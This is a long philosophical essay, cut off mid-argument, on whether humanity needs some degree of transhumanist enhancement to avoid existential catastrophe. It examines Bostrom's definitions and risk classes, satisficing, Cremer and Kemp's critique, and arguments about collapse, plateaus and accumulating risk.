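# Does humanity need some degree of transhumanism to avoid catastrophe and secure a good enough future?

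## What the claim says, and the weaker and stronger forms it takes

Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to improve human capacities beyond their natural range. Its defenders usually point to benefits such as longer lives, sharper minds and less misery. Some philosophers have argued that such changes are necessary, because human beings as they are now will probably destroy themselves or settle for a future well short of what anyone should accept. Opponents reply that treaties, decent government, restraint and ordinary technology can prevent these outcomes, or that tampering with human nature is itself one of the gravest dangers.

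The question is whether people with today's bodies and minds can bring about a future that lasts and is worth having, or whether some of them must first change their bodies or minds. Two imagined worlds that have survived to the year 2500 show the difference. In one, governments agreed on treaties against the worst weapons and kept to them, laboratories learned to produce a vaccine within weeks of an outbreak, and people have much the same brains as their ancestors had in 2026. In the other, governments tried the same treaties and failed, and the danger passed only because nearly everyone took a treatment that made cruelty and recklessness rare. The dispute is over whether the first world is a real possibility and, if it is, whether it would be good enough.

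### Transhumanism, enhancement and therapy

In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the World Transhumanist Association, Nick Bostrom (2003) defines transhumanism as a movement whose members hold that people can and should use reason to improve the human condition fundamentally, above all by eliminating ageing and increasing intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. He also uses the word for the study of the promise and dangers of technologies that could do this. Max More's 1990 definition, which he quotes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, goes further by including the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" in the aim. Neither definition implies that these changes are necessary, since someone can think them possible and desirable without thinking that disaster will follow if nobody makes them.

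Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, splits the position into a descriptive part, that present and foreseeable technologies will make it possible to alter persons and the world radically, and a normative part, that people ought to speed up the development of those technologies. Some of the movement's most worried critics accept the first part but reject the second.

A posthuman is a being whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. In the FAQ, Bostrom insists that a posthuman must come from radical modification of a human's brain and body or be an artificial mind from the start; thinking about oneself differently is not enough. He also warns that the word does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. He considers "transhuman", the name for the stage in between, too vague to settle who qualifies. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of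 Transhumanism*, a critical history of the movement, agrees that there is no fixed point at which a person becomes transhuman, and remarks that in a sense people already are, given how far technology has extended their lives and their access to knowledge. In that loose sense, "humanity needs some transhumanism" is true but uninteresting. The claim is substantive only if there is a line between what people already do and what transhumanists propose.

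People usually draw the line between therapy and enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard usage, in which an enhancement is a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what a person needs to restore or sustain health. Whether a technique counts as an enhancement therefore depends on how it is used. The same operation that treats a cyclist's injured ankle is an enhancement if surgeons perform it on a healthy ankle to help her win races. This makes "enhancement technologies" hard to ban as a class, because developers can nearly always point to some therapeutic use. Enhancements also act on particular traits rather than whole persons, which brings trade-offs. Making someone more altruistic, for instance, might weaken the skills she needs to look after herself.

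Doctors and philosophers have drawn the line in at least three ways: by what the medical profession accepts as treatment, by the normal functioning of people of similar age and sex, and by whether someone has a diagnosable disease. Four cases show how much depends on which standard we choose.

Reading glasses are harder to classify than they look. By sixty almost everybody struggles to focus on a page, so a sixty-year-old with glasses sees better than is normal for her age. The glasses are therefore an enhancement by the second test, but a treatment by the third, because her difficulty focusing is a recognised complaint. Most writers on the subject would leave glasses out of the discussion because they change nothing inside the body.

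Vaccines are harder to classify, and their classification matters more here. A vaccine raises a healthy person's resistance to a disease above the normal range, sometimes above anything typical of the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for the normal-functioning test, because nearly everyone regards vaccination as proper medicine. The phrase "or sustain health" in the definition lets vaccines count as medicine, since their purpose is to keep well people well. If they counted as enhancements, anyone who thought the world needed vaccines to get through a pandemic would have to accept that humanity needs enhancement, which would settle the debate by definition. It makes more sense to treat them as ordinary medicine.

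In embryo selection, doctors test several embryos and implant one. Parents can use it to prevent a disease, such as cystic fibrosis, or to seek an enhancement, such as higher intelligence. The case is unusual because no individual improves. The parents choose which child will exist, so the gain appears only in a comparison between generations. A single round of selection also stays within the present human range, since every embryo is an ordinary combination of its parents' genes.

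Mind uploading is at the radical end of transhumanism. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes three steps: scan a brain in enough detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer. This goes beyond any ordinary idea of health, though a dying patient might call it therapy, because the resulting mind would not age, could keep backups of itself, and on fast hardware might think thousands or even millions of times faster than a brain.

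### Four degrees of change

Arguments for altering human beings land on very different parts of the ground between glasses and uploading. Four steps divide it, coarsely:

1. Ordinary technology and institutions. People keep the capacities they have and rely on treaties, courts, schools, vaccines and computers.
2. Modest enhancement within the present human range. Drugs, devices or embryo selection bring many people closer to levels of intelligence, health or kindness that some human beings already reach.
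3. Radical enhancement of some people. Part of the population acquires capacities that no human being has ever had, and lives alongside the rest.
4. Replacement of humanity by posthuman successors. Ordinary humans are gone, and altered descendants, uploads or artificial minds carry on in their place.

The steps don't separate how far capacities rise from how many people are involved, though the two can vary independently. A drug that made every adult on Earth slightly more patient would belong to step two, while brain implants for a few hundred scientists would belong to step three. At step four, posthuman successors could replace humanity without anyone ever having enhanced a human being, because Bostrom allows for posthumans that are wholly artificial.

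Step one is also broader than it looks. In his 2009 paper, Bostrom uses "technology" to mean all instrumentally useful information that a culture can pass on, such as language, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual for running meetings. Nobody denies that humanity needs technology in this sense, so the disagreement starts at step two.

### A posthuman condition without posthumans

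The same paper contains a second measure of change, which readers easily mistake for the first. Bostrom sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a lasting plateau, and posthumanity. A "posthuman condition", as he uses the phrase there, is one with at least one of these features:

- a population of more than a trillion persons
- a life expectancy above 500 years
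- a large share of people whose mental abilities lie more than two standard deviations beyond those of the cleverest human today
- almost total control, for most people most of the time, over what their senses take in
- psychological suffering that has become a rare occurrence
- any other change of comparable size or depth

He admits that the list is vague and somewhat arbitrary, but insists that it does not require direct modification of human nature. The list describes a level of technological or economic development so high that human life would be radically different, whatever caused the difference.

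The individual criteria support his claim. A trillion people with ordinary bodies, living in settlements across the solar system, would meet the first. Very good virtual reality might meet the fourth, and prosperity and better psychiatry could conceivably meet the fifth. But a life expectancy of 500 years would require interfering with ageing, and minds well beyond the cleverest human alive would put the world at step three or four. A posthuman condition is therefore compatible with every step on the scale, including the first. Showing that humanity will never be safe until it reaches a posthuman condition would not show that anyone needs an altered brain.

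Bostrom does not always use the word this way. The FAQ, as described above, ties it to changed brains and bodies. His shorter *The Future of Humanity* is a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of technology, published in the same year under the same title. In it he calls it myopic to assume that, if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, technology will never transform human nature into some kind of "posthuman" nature. What he means by posthumanity in a given quotation therefore depends on which text it comes from.

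### Catastrophe, and what is good enough

Humanity might need such changes for two purposes. One is to avoid existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) uses this idea to cover both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development, so a civilisation that survived but was stuck forever at a low level could also count. He deliberately refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than *Homo sapiens*, so replacement by posthuman successors does not automatically count as a catastrophe, though it could be one if the successors lacked whatever makes a future worth having.

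The other purpose is to reach a future that is good enough, and satisficing is a useful notion here. Herbert Simon, who worked on decision-making in economics and computer science, coined the term for choice by agents with limited knowledge and powers of calculation. Byron recounts in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that Simon thought the classic rules of rational choice required skills no human has. In his much simpler alternative, the agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. If she cannot see all the options at once, she searches until she finds a satisfactory one. Someone choosing a wine for dinner, for example, can take the first satisfactory bottle she finds without ranking every bottle in the shop.

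The philosopher Michael Slote applied the idea to ethics and made it stronger. He held that an agent may settle even when she knows that something better is within reach, not just when finding the best is beyond her, as in Simon's account. Common-sense morality similarly leaves heroic acts optional. In Byron's example, a person who has two bottles in front of him and prefers the Zinfandel may still reasonably open the Shiraz. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and their objections come up later, in the discussion of the quality of the future.

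Following Simon, one could argue that nobody can rank all possible futures, so humanity should set a standard and look for a path that meets it. Following Slote, one could add that a human future that meets the standard is permissible even if a posthuman one would be far better. Both arguments require a standard, which the rest of the discussion calls the value target.

Simon's rule has to be modified to apply here, however. In its original form, it selects an action whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. No policy for the next thousand years meets that condition, with or without enhancement, so the rule has to take account of probabilities. Bostrom's own rule of thumb, maxipok, is one way to do this. It sets a satisficing target, an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, and maximises the probability of reaching it.

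### Four blanks

No one can check the claim that humanity needs transhumanism until its author states which danger, which value target, what period, and what degree of transformation they mean. The full claim is then that, over that period, humanity cannot avoid the danger, or reach the target, without at least that degree of transformation.

The claim is stronger if it says we need more enhancement, or need it for a more modest outcome or a shorter period. If people cannot survive even one century without enhancement, they cannot survive a hundred centuries without it, but they might survive one century without it and still not survive a hundred. Likewise, saying that bare survival requires posthumans is a much stronger claim than saying that paradise requires them. The danger the claim names also matters, because different dangers call for different remedies. If the danger is malice, raising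 everyone's intelligence may do nothing or make things worse. If it is a slow collective blunder, making people kinder may not help much.

A weak version of the claim is that at some point before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now, at least some people will need modest enhancement for intelligent life from Earth to continue elsewhere. This version is weak because it covers an enormous period, concerns only the continuation of intelligent life, and involves little change. It is still open to doubt, because Bostrom expects that a technologically mature civilisation (one whose productivity and control over nature are near the feasible maximum) could settle space with self-replicating machines. Even if true, it would give people alive today almost no guidance.

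Thomas reports a strong version of the claim from the "singularitarian" wing of the movement, whose members expect artificial intelligence to far surpass human intelligence soon and suddenly. Some of them think humanity's only hope of surviving that event is to fuse human minds with computers. Stated in full, the claim is that *in the near future, humanity will not survive machines that vastly outstrip it unless people radically enhance their own minds.* This is very hard to establish, because it says that even survival, a very low target, requires a high degree of enhancement within a short period. A single credible way to control such machines, or to refrain from building them, would be enough to refute it.

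Thomas also quotes David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, as saying that only high technology can ever eradicate suffering and that "compassion alone is not enough". Pearce may well be right, but his conclusion depends heavily on the goal he chooses. If the standard is a world with no suffering, it is easy to believe that creatures with present-day nervous systems will never meet it. A reader who would be content with a world in which suffering is uncommon and mostly mild has been given no reason to draw the same conclusion.

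### Necessary, sufficient, the best bet, permitted

Even when the claim's other terms are specified, "need" can stand for several different claims. Enhancement is *necessary* if humanity cannot succeed without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees success. A population of brilliant people could still blunder into a war, so higher intelligence might be necessary for survival without being sufficient. Conversely, a drug that left everyone incapable of violence might be sufficient to end war but not necessary, if disarmament would also end it.

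The claim that enhancement is the *best bet* is comparative. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 30 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years without enhancement and a 40 per cent chance with it. Enhancement is then the better policy, but it is not necessary, because humanity could last without it, or close to sufficient, because the chance of failure is still 60 per cent.

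Verdoux makes a claim of this kind. He is a pessimist who rejects the idea that history is a record of progress, and he grants that the transhumanist route may raise the probability of self-annihilation. He nonetheless calls it the safest route. The alternatives he considers are broad relinquishment of dangerous technologies, carrying on much as now, and returning to a life without advanced technology. His thesis does not commit him to the view that humanity is doomed if it takes any other route. He cites Mark Walker, whose argument is discussed later, as an ally.

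The necessity claim and the best-bet claim require different rebuttals. To defeat the necessity claim, a critic has to describe one credible path to the target without the stated degree of enhancement. That path could be narrow and unlikely, in which case it wouldn't weaken the best-bet claim. Evidence that enhancement is dangerous counts directly against the best-bet claim but doesn't refute the necessity claim, since enhancement could be dangerous and still be the only way to reach the target.

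A separate claim, and the one transhumanists make most consistently, is that enhancement should be *permitted*. In the FAQ, Bostrom describes the goal as a world where people may choose whether to be enhanced and others respect their choice. Thomas finds the same idea in the principle of "morphological freedom", each person's right to modify their body or to refuse modification. Someone could hold this view simply out of respect for autonomy, while believing that humanity would do perfectly well if nobody chose enhancement.

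A right to refuse enhancement is hard to reconcile with the strongest necessity claims. If humanity can survive only when practically everyone has been made less dangerous, protecting that right leaves the danger in place, so anyone who makes this claim has to choose between the right and enhancing nearly everyone. The conflict disappears if it is enough for some people to accept enhancement voluntarily. A claim that "some enhancement" is necessary therefore leaves open the important question of who must be enhanced.

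## When remaining human is itself counted as a catastrophe

The simplest argument that humanity needs enhancement depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. If the term covers every future in which people never become posthuman, then avoiding catastrophe requires becoming posthuman by definition, without any prediction of war or plague. Bostrom's first classification of existential risks comes close to this definition, but his later one leaves much more room for people to remain human without that counting as a catastrophe.

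### Bostrom's two classifications

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines existential risk in much the same terms as in his 2013 paper. He sorts the possible disasters into four classes, whose names he took partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either by accident or because someone meant it to.
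- Crunches: human life continues in some form, but something permanently thwarts its potential to develop into posthumanity.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

In a footnote he explains that "posthumanity" here means a society of technologically highly enhanced beings, which is narrower than the "posthuman condition" of his 2009 paper. So a crunch is a future in which humans survive but can never become highly enhanced.

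Some of Bostrom's crunches would be bad on any view. A society might collapse after using up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, and never rebuild. A fundamentalist world government might use surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently. But he also lists "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world proves too difficult. People could govern themselves well and spend centuries trying to enhance themselves, and they would still have suffered an existential catastrophe if they failed. Bostrom acknowledges that this follows from how he defines the term, and adds that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding one. He also thinks crunches are much less likely than bangs and advises readers not to let them dominate their thinking.

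In 2013 Bostrom dropped Eliot and built four new classes around technological maturity, meaning near-maximal productivity and control over nature.

| Class | Does humanity reach technological maturity? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out prematurely |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Civilisation collapses for good, collapses again and again, or levels off |
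| Flawed realization | Yes | Humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes | Prospects are good at first, and later events ruin them permanently |

His example of a flawed realization is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Deciding whether a future is a flawed realization takes a value judgement, as he says, whereas extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria. But calling stagnation a *catastrophe* is also a value judgement.

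The new classes require capabilities and no longer require enhanced beings. Bostrom's examples include settling space with self-replicating probes, modifying human biology, and building artificial minds.

### Why "humanity" does not mean *Homo sapiens*

Bostrom counts all intelligent life from Earth as "humanity" because he sees no reason to suppose that the biological idea of a species captures what we have reason to value. By "intelligent" he means capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If our descendants changed so much over many generations that they could no longer interbreed with people of today, humanity would be extinct in the strict biological sense, even if every generation raised its children in peace and nobody died early. Bostrom thinks such a change might be very desirable, depending on what our descendants became.

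In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) asks which values such different kinds of "humanity" could share, and objects that such a universal category neglects people's actual lives. His question about values is fair, because anyone who uses the wide definition has to judge the successors by some standard, and the definition doesn't provide one. Narrowing it to *Homo sapiens* wouldn't provide one either, since living people already disagree about what matters.

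Bostrom goes further, writing that permanently closing off any possibility of transforming human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". This is the closest he comes in the 2013 paper to saying that remaining human would be a disaster.

### The argument in premises

Bostrom does not set out a proof that humanity needs enhancement. To get one from his later definitions, a reader would have to argue roughly as follows:

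1. If humanity permanently fails to reach technological maturity, it has suffered an existential catastrophe.
2. A technologically mature civilisation is able to modify and enhance human biology.
3. A humanity that stays unmodified forever never has that ability.
4. So a humanity that stays unmodified forever has suffered an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is false because people can have an ability and never use it. Bostrom says in a note that a mature civilisation need not deploy all the technologies on his list, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it decided to. A civilisation could have settlements around many stars and doctors who can rewrite any genome, and still decide against enhancement each time a generation debates it. This civilisation would be mature, so it would be neither extinct nor stagnant.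 One could still call it a flawed realization, but only by arguing that unmodified lives achieve a small part of the value that was available. That claim about how good human lives can be needs support from outside the definition.

The definition also doesn't imply that people must enhance themselves to *reach* maturity. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation either to be superintelligent or to have superintelligent machines to advise it, and the second option leaves human brains as they are. Enhancement might still be necessary if ordinary people could never build such machines safely, but someone would have to establish that limit on human competence separately.

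Bostrom's remark about foreclosure applies only to a ban on enhancement that can never be lifted, and even there he qualifies it with "may". Any later generation could repeal a treaty that bans enhancement, but none could lift a ban imposed by a regime whose surveillance and drugs were effective enough to make it permanent. The populations under these two bans might have identical bodies and brains for a million years, yet only the one under the regime would have lost the possibility of change.

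Bostrom has a good reason to worry about the second ban. He argues that our understanding of value might well be confused, so we should preserve and if possible improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. An irrevocable ban would remove an option that wiser people might want. But the same reasoning counts against irrevocable enhancement, because a treatment that changed everyone's motives so thoroughly that nobody could wish to undo it would also close off options. Bostrom himself asks that our values not be corrupted on the way to a better state. The argument from uncertainty therefore supports keeping enhancement available, which is close to the transhumanist case for permitting it, but it doesn't establish that anyone has a duty to be enhanced.

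The remaining premise is that failing to reach maturity is a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that mature technology could produce outcomes of enormous value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He openly assumes a simplified moral theory in which the value of lives adds up, and a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He then argues that other outlooks support the same conclusion. He quotes at length the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes seeking a more just and peaceful society, pursuing scientific knowledge, and continuing artistic traditions.

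Adams's view gives strong reasons to prevent extinction, which would end every part of the project, but weaker reasons to count a plateau as a catastrophe. A world whose technology had levelled off could still become more just, and its musicians could keep composing, though scientific progress might eventually stop. I think much the same is true of the duty to pass on an inheritance, which Bostrom also mentions, because people on a plateau can hand on what they received.

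### A billion good years

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). They say that scholars who define catastrophe as the loss of a technologically mature future have built these beliefs into a term that looks neutral.

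Cremer and Kemp's main example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, however well people live, and so is a nuclear war that kills everyone in the near future. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. Yet Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity dies out at the hard physical limits of the universe after realising a reasonably large part of its potential.

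The definition also affects what people recommend. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction if it continues all its research, and a 5 per cent risk if it permanently gives up the most dangerous lines and so never reaches maturity. Giving them up looks much safer, but under Bostrom's definition it makes catastrophe certain. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, because we either develop technologies so dangerous that they seem to require mass surveillance, or stop and bring about the failure we wanted to avoid. The definition therefore rules out relinquishment, one of the main rivals to enhancement, before anyone has compared the risks.

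In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods (2021) similarly complain that the definition turns posthuman futures from a possibility into an obligation. This is a fair criticism of the 2002 classes but overstated for those of 2013, which require the power to create posthumans and leave open whether anyone uses it. Schuster and Woods also object to what the definition excludes. Bostrom's 2002 paper places a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade among the "endurable" disasters because humanity could eventually recover, though he says plainly that endurable does not mean acceptable. Even so, a peaceful world that never advances falls into a graver category than a decade of global tyranny, which makes sense only if the lost future matters far more than what people suffer or enjoy in the meantime.

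### How unusual are these values?

Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they argue that a small group with unusual values should not set the terms for research that concerns everybody. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men, and the respondents' median age was in the early thirties.

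They have less evidence about the general public. They cite work by Caviola and colleagues in which support for adding future people depended on the context. They also cite a study by Schubert and colleagues in which lay judgements about extinction partly matched the experts' arguments but shifted with how the questions were framed. They say nobody knows how many people would accept some or all of transhumanism if asked.

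This evidence makes it likely that few people hold all of these views. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would consider a billion equitable years without progress a catastrophe, which is the relevant question here, because the surveys as Cremer and Kemp describe them did not include it. We also can't learn much about it from who joined a transhumanist association in 2007. Someone could also regard permanent stagnation as a terrible loss without being a utilitarian, for instance because she values scientific discovery for its own sake.

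Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four studies, a remedy that does not depend on the surveys. Two, mainly philosophical, would cover whether and why human extinction would be bad, and which forms of society are good or bad. The other two, mainly scientific, would cover what causes global catastrophes and what could cause human extinction. A virologist could then estimate the chance that an engineered disease kills everyone without first deciding whether people ought to settle the galaxy. Cremer and Kemp accept that some overlap will remain, because judging whether a precaution is proportionate always involves values. They also say the division would prevent a confusion in which journalists have repeatedly reported Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

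### Must all catastrophes be equally bad?

Defenders of the definition can reply that Cremer and Kemp read too much into it. Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, as a sprained wrist and a broken spine are both injuries. Bostrom says explicitly that badness is not part of the definition. He allows that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. So he can consistently count the billion-year society as a catastrophe and prefer it to a nuclear war that kills everyone.

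The reply rebuts the charge that the definition itself makes the two equivalent. But Bostrom also describes the other classes as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, and his rule of thumb, maxipok, does not distinguish between them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one policy carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, while a second carries no risk of extinction but an 11 per cent risk of the equitable billion-year plateau. Both otherwise lead to an OK outcome. Maxipok favours the first policy, because it gives a 90 per cent chance of an OK outcome and the second gives only 89. Most people would surely choose the second. Bostrom can say that maxipok is only a rule of thumb and make an exception, but he then has to rank the catastrophes, and that ranking will determine how much anyone should sacrifice to avoid remaining human.

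### Ord's broader notion of potential

A different defence removes technological maturity from the definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which Cremer and Kemp report he takes to be the entire set of futures open to us. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security, and then undertake a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future. On this account, an unmodified humanity that keeps its options open has lost nothing essential and can postpone the question of enhancement until it has thought harder about it.

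Ord hopes for more than preservation, and in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* he speaks of protecting humanity so that it can "grow into something even more amazing". Cremer and Kemp see the same hope in the last chapter of *The Precipice*, which in their account discusses transhumanist expansion into space at length and with admiration. They suspect that a neutral-sounding word now expresses the old values, and they prefer Bostrom's openness because readers can at least see what they are asked to accept.

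They also argue that the plan is circular. If humanity can work out what its potential is only during the Long Reflection, it can't know beforehand which risks threaten that potential, or when it is secure enough to start reflecting. They concede a partial answer, since almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove a great many plausibly good futures at once. People can therefore agree to prevent some disasters without agreeing on an ideal. The circularity matters more for cases such as a permanent ban on enhancement, where people disagree about whether the lost futures were worth having.

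Whether remaining human counts as a catastrophe can depend on how we measure the loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions and discusses whether to frame them in terms of lost potential or lost expected value, where expected value is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose that without a permanent ban on enhancement, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 50 per cent chance of a posthuman future worth 100. With the ban, there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of a lasting human future worth 60. The ban raises expected value from 50 to 54, so it is an improvement by that measure. But it also lowers the value of the best attainable future from 100 to 60, which is a serious loss if we measure potential that way.

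If the human future were worth only 1, the ban would be disastrous by both definitions. Neither definition determines whether the actual value is closer to 60 or 1, so anyone who calls staying human permanently a catastrophe still has to argue that a human future would be worth very little compared with the alternatives.

### If catastrophe means extinction or collapse

Suppose we leave the contested cases aside and use "catastrophe" only for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, gives the same two examples of how humanity could lose its potential. An unmodified humanity that goes on living in a working civilisation has then suffered no catastrophe, so the argument from the definition fails. The necessity claim becomes a prediction that, over some stated period, humanity will die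 out or civilisation will collapse for good unless at least some people are enhanced. Its defenders have to name the cause and show that nothing short of enhancement would remove it.

Natural hazards are a weak argument for transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp quote Ord's claim that ending all further technological development would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". They reply that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that present technology and redirected resources could not protect us, and they cite a best guess for natural extinction risk of at most 0.05 per cent per century. Even if Ord is right, unenhanced people can build the telescopes and rockets needed to detect and deflect an asteroid.

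Dangers that people create themselves are a more promising basis for the necessity claim. In the opening chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. He proposes that we manage today's risks, avert tomorrow's, and become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks". A society can change its laws, schools and habits without altering anyone's biology. Ord's diagnosis therefore implies a need for enhancement only if people as they are cannot build and keep the society Ord describes, or if no civilisation near our present level of technology can last.

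## Whether humanity could stay as it is for a very long time

The fullest argument that no civilisation near our present level of technology can last is in Bostrom's longer 2009 paper, *The Future of Humanity*. He proceeds by elimination:

1. In the long run humanity dies out, collapses and recovers without end, levels off on a plateau, or reaches a posthuman condition.
2. Endless collapse and recovery is very unlikely.
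3. A permanent plateau is very unlikely too.
4. So humanity will very probably either die out or reach a posthuman condition.

A posthuman condition is the radically changed situation described earlier, which need not involve altered bodies or brains. Extinction here means dying out with no successors, so a species that turns into something else is classed as posthuman, not extinct. Bostrom suggests a horizon of a hundred thousand years when he discusses extinction, though he thinks a few hundred or a few thousand years might be enough for any of the four futures to play out.

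### Why collapse would not repeat for ever

Many societies have collapsed, but always locally, and others carried on where they left off. Bostrom expects that survivors would rebuild even after a global collapse, because he finds it hard to think of a disaster that would spare the species but make rebuilding permanently impossible. His 2002 list of crunches did include one candidate, the exhaustion of easily reached fuel and minerals. The rebuilt civilisation might also collapse.

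For civilisation to keep collapsing and recovering forever, something must bring it down everywhere, leave survivors, and happen again however much the survivors learn from the ruins. Few causes meet all three conditions. If the cause were nuclear war, then in a thousand cycles every civilisation would have to rediscover the bomb and fail to control it, even though some would have different governments, different rivalries and perhaps written records of the last war. Every war would also have to leave survivors. Bostrom compares the cause to a finely set thermostat that keeps civilisation within a narrow range.

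If each round of collapse and recovery has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the pattern, upwards or downwards, the chance that the pattern lasts a thousand rounds is about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom points out more generally that the cycle is certain to end unless the chance of a breakout shrinks towards zero fast enough. This is a good argument against endless collapse but a weak one against a long run of collapses. With the same 1 per cent chance, the pattern has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds, which could easily take ten thousand years.

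### Why a plateau needs an explanation

A plateau could begin now or after some further growth. Bostrom thinks a plateau starting now is very unlikely, since humanity would have reached its final state in the middle of the fastest change in its history. Writing in 2007, he calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, it would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100. He takes a later plateau more seriously and looks for what could cause it.

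He argues that physical law can't explain why humanity would stay as it is, because the laws we know seem to allow both a posthuman condition and the machines needed to build one. Difficulty is a better explanation, but if the path consists of many hard but feasible steps, humanity will just take a long time. Progress would stop only if every path required an enormously complicated system that tolerated no errors and that engineers could not build by trial and error or test in parts.

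Systems of roughly this kind may exist. Bostrom cites Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety devices often backfire because they make a system more complicated. Extra guards at a weapons site, for example, increase the chance that one of them is working for the thieves. But such a barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route at once. It would also have to block every feature on Bostrom's list, because any one of them is enough. Even if nobody ever learned to slow ageing, for instance, the population could still pass a trillion.

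He bases this reasoning on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that unless research effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares this to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. He admits that the conjecture could be false, since some capabilities might stay out of reach however long people tried.

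Even if further advances would eventually happen, they could take so long that humanity would effectively be on a plateau. If the next major advance takes a hundred years and each one after it takes ten times as long as the last, the eighth will take a billion years, even though every step is feasible and no law or barrier prevents it. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the steps not to become harder much faster than people become better at taking them. Past growth suggests this but can't prove it.

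### Giving up technology for good

People might also decide to stop. Bostrom sets four conditions that such a decision would have to meet before it could explain a permanent plateau:

- **It must arise.** Enough people must become unwilling to continue, against the present momentum of research and invention.
- **It must be global.** No country and no underground movement can be left to carry on the work.
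- **It must last.** Nobody may overturn it for tens of thousands of years, and longer still if the plateau is to be permanent.
- **It must not itself transform the human condition.** If the authorities keep the ban in place with mind-control drugs or total surveillance, the result may already be a posthuman condition.

The global condition is hard to meet because countries compete. In the shorter paper, Bostrom writes that when one country or culture chose policies that stopped growth, others kept developing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single independent agent at the top, would have no outside rival, and new surveillance methods might protect it from revolt.

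Making the ban last is harder still. If each generation of twenty-five years had a 99.9 per cent chance of renewing it, the ban would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, but less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting a hundred thousand. No human law has a record that good. A free society that reconsidered the ban in each generation would probably lift it at some point. A singleton that never allowed the question to come up might keep it longer, and Bostrom grants that for this reason a plateau is somewhat more likely to last than endless collapse.

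He deals with the singleton through the last condition on his list, which admits any other change comparable in size to the rest. This is the weakest part of his argument. A police state full of ordinary people, with normal lifespans and levels of misery, has none of the specific features on the list, so it could qualify as posthuman only under that last condition. If the condition covers a thorough tyranny, a plateau under a tyrant becomes impossible by definition, and "posthumanity" includes a future that no transhumanist wants. It seems better to say that a permanent plateau is possible but would probably require a government few people would choose.

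None of this applies to narrower restraint. A treaty against engineered plagues could prevent them for a few centuries without causing a plateau, then lapse because vaccines had made it unnecessary.

### How small risks add up

Even if humanity could hold still, it might not be safe while it did so. Let *r* be the risk of existential catastrophe in each century. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − *r*, and if the risk stays the same, the chance of getting through *t* centuries is

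(1 − *r*)^*t*.

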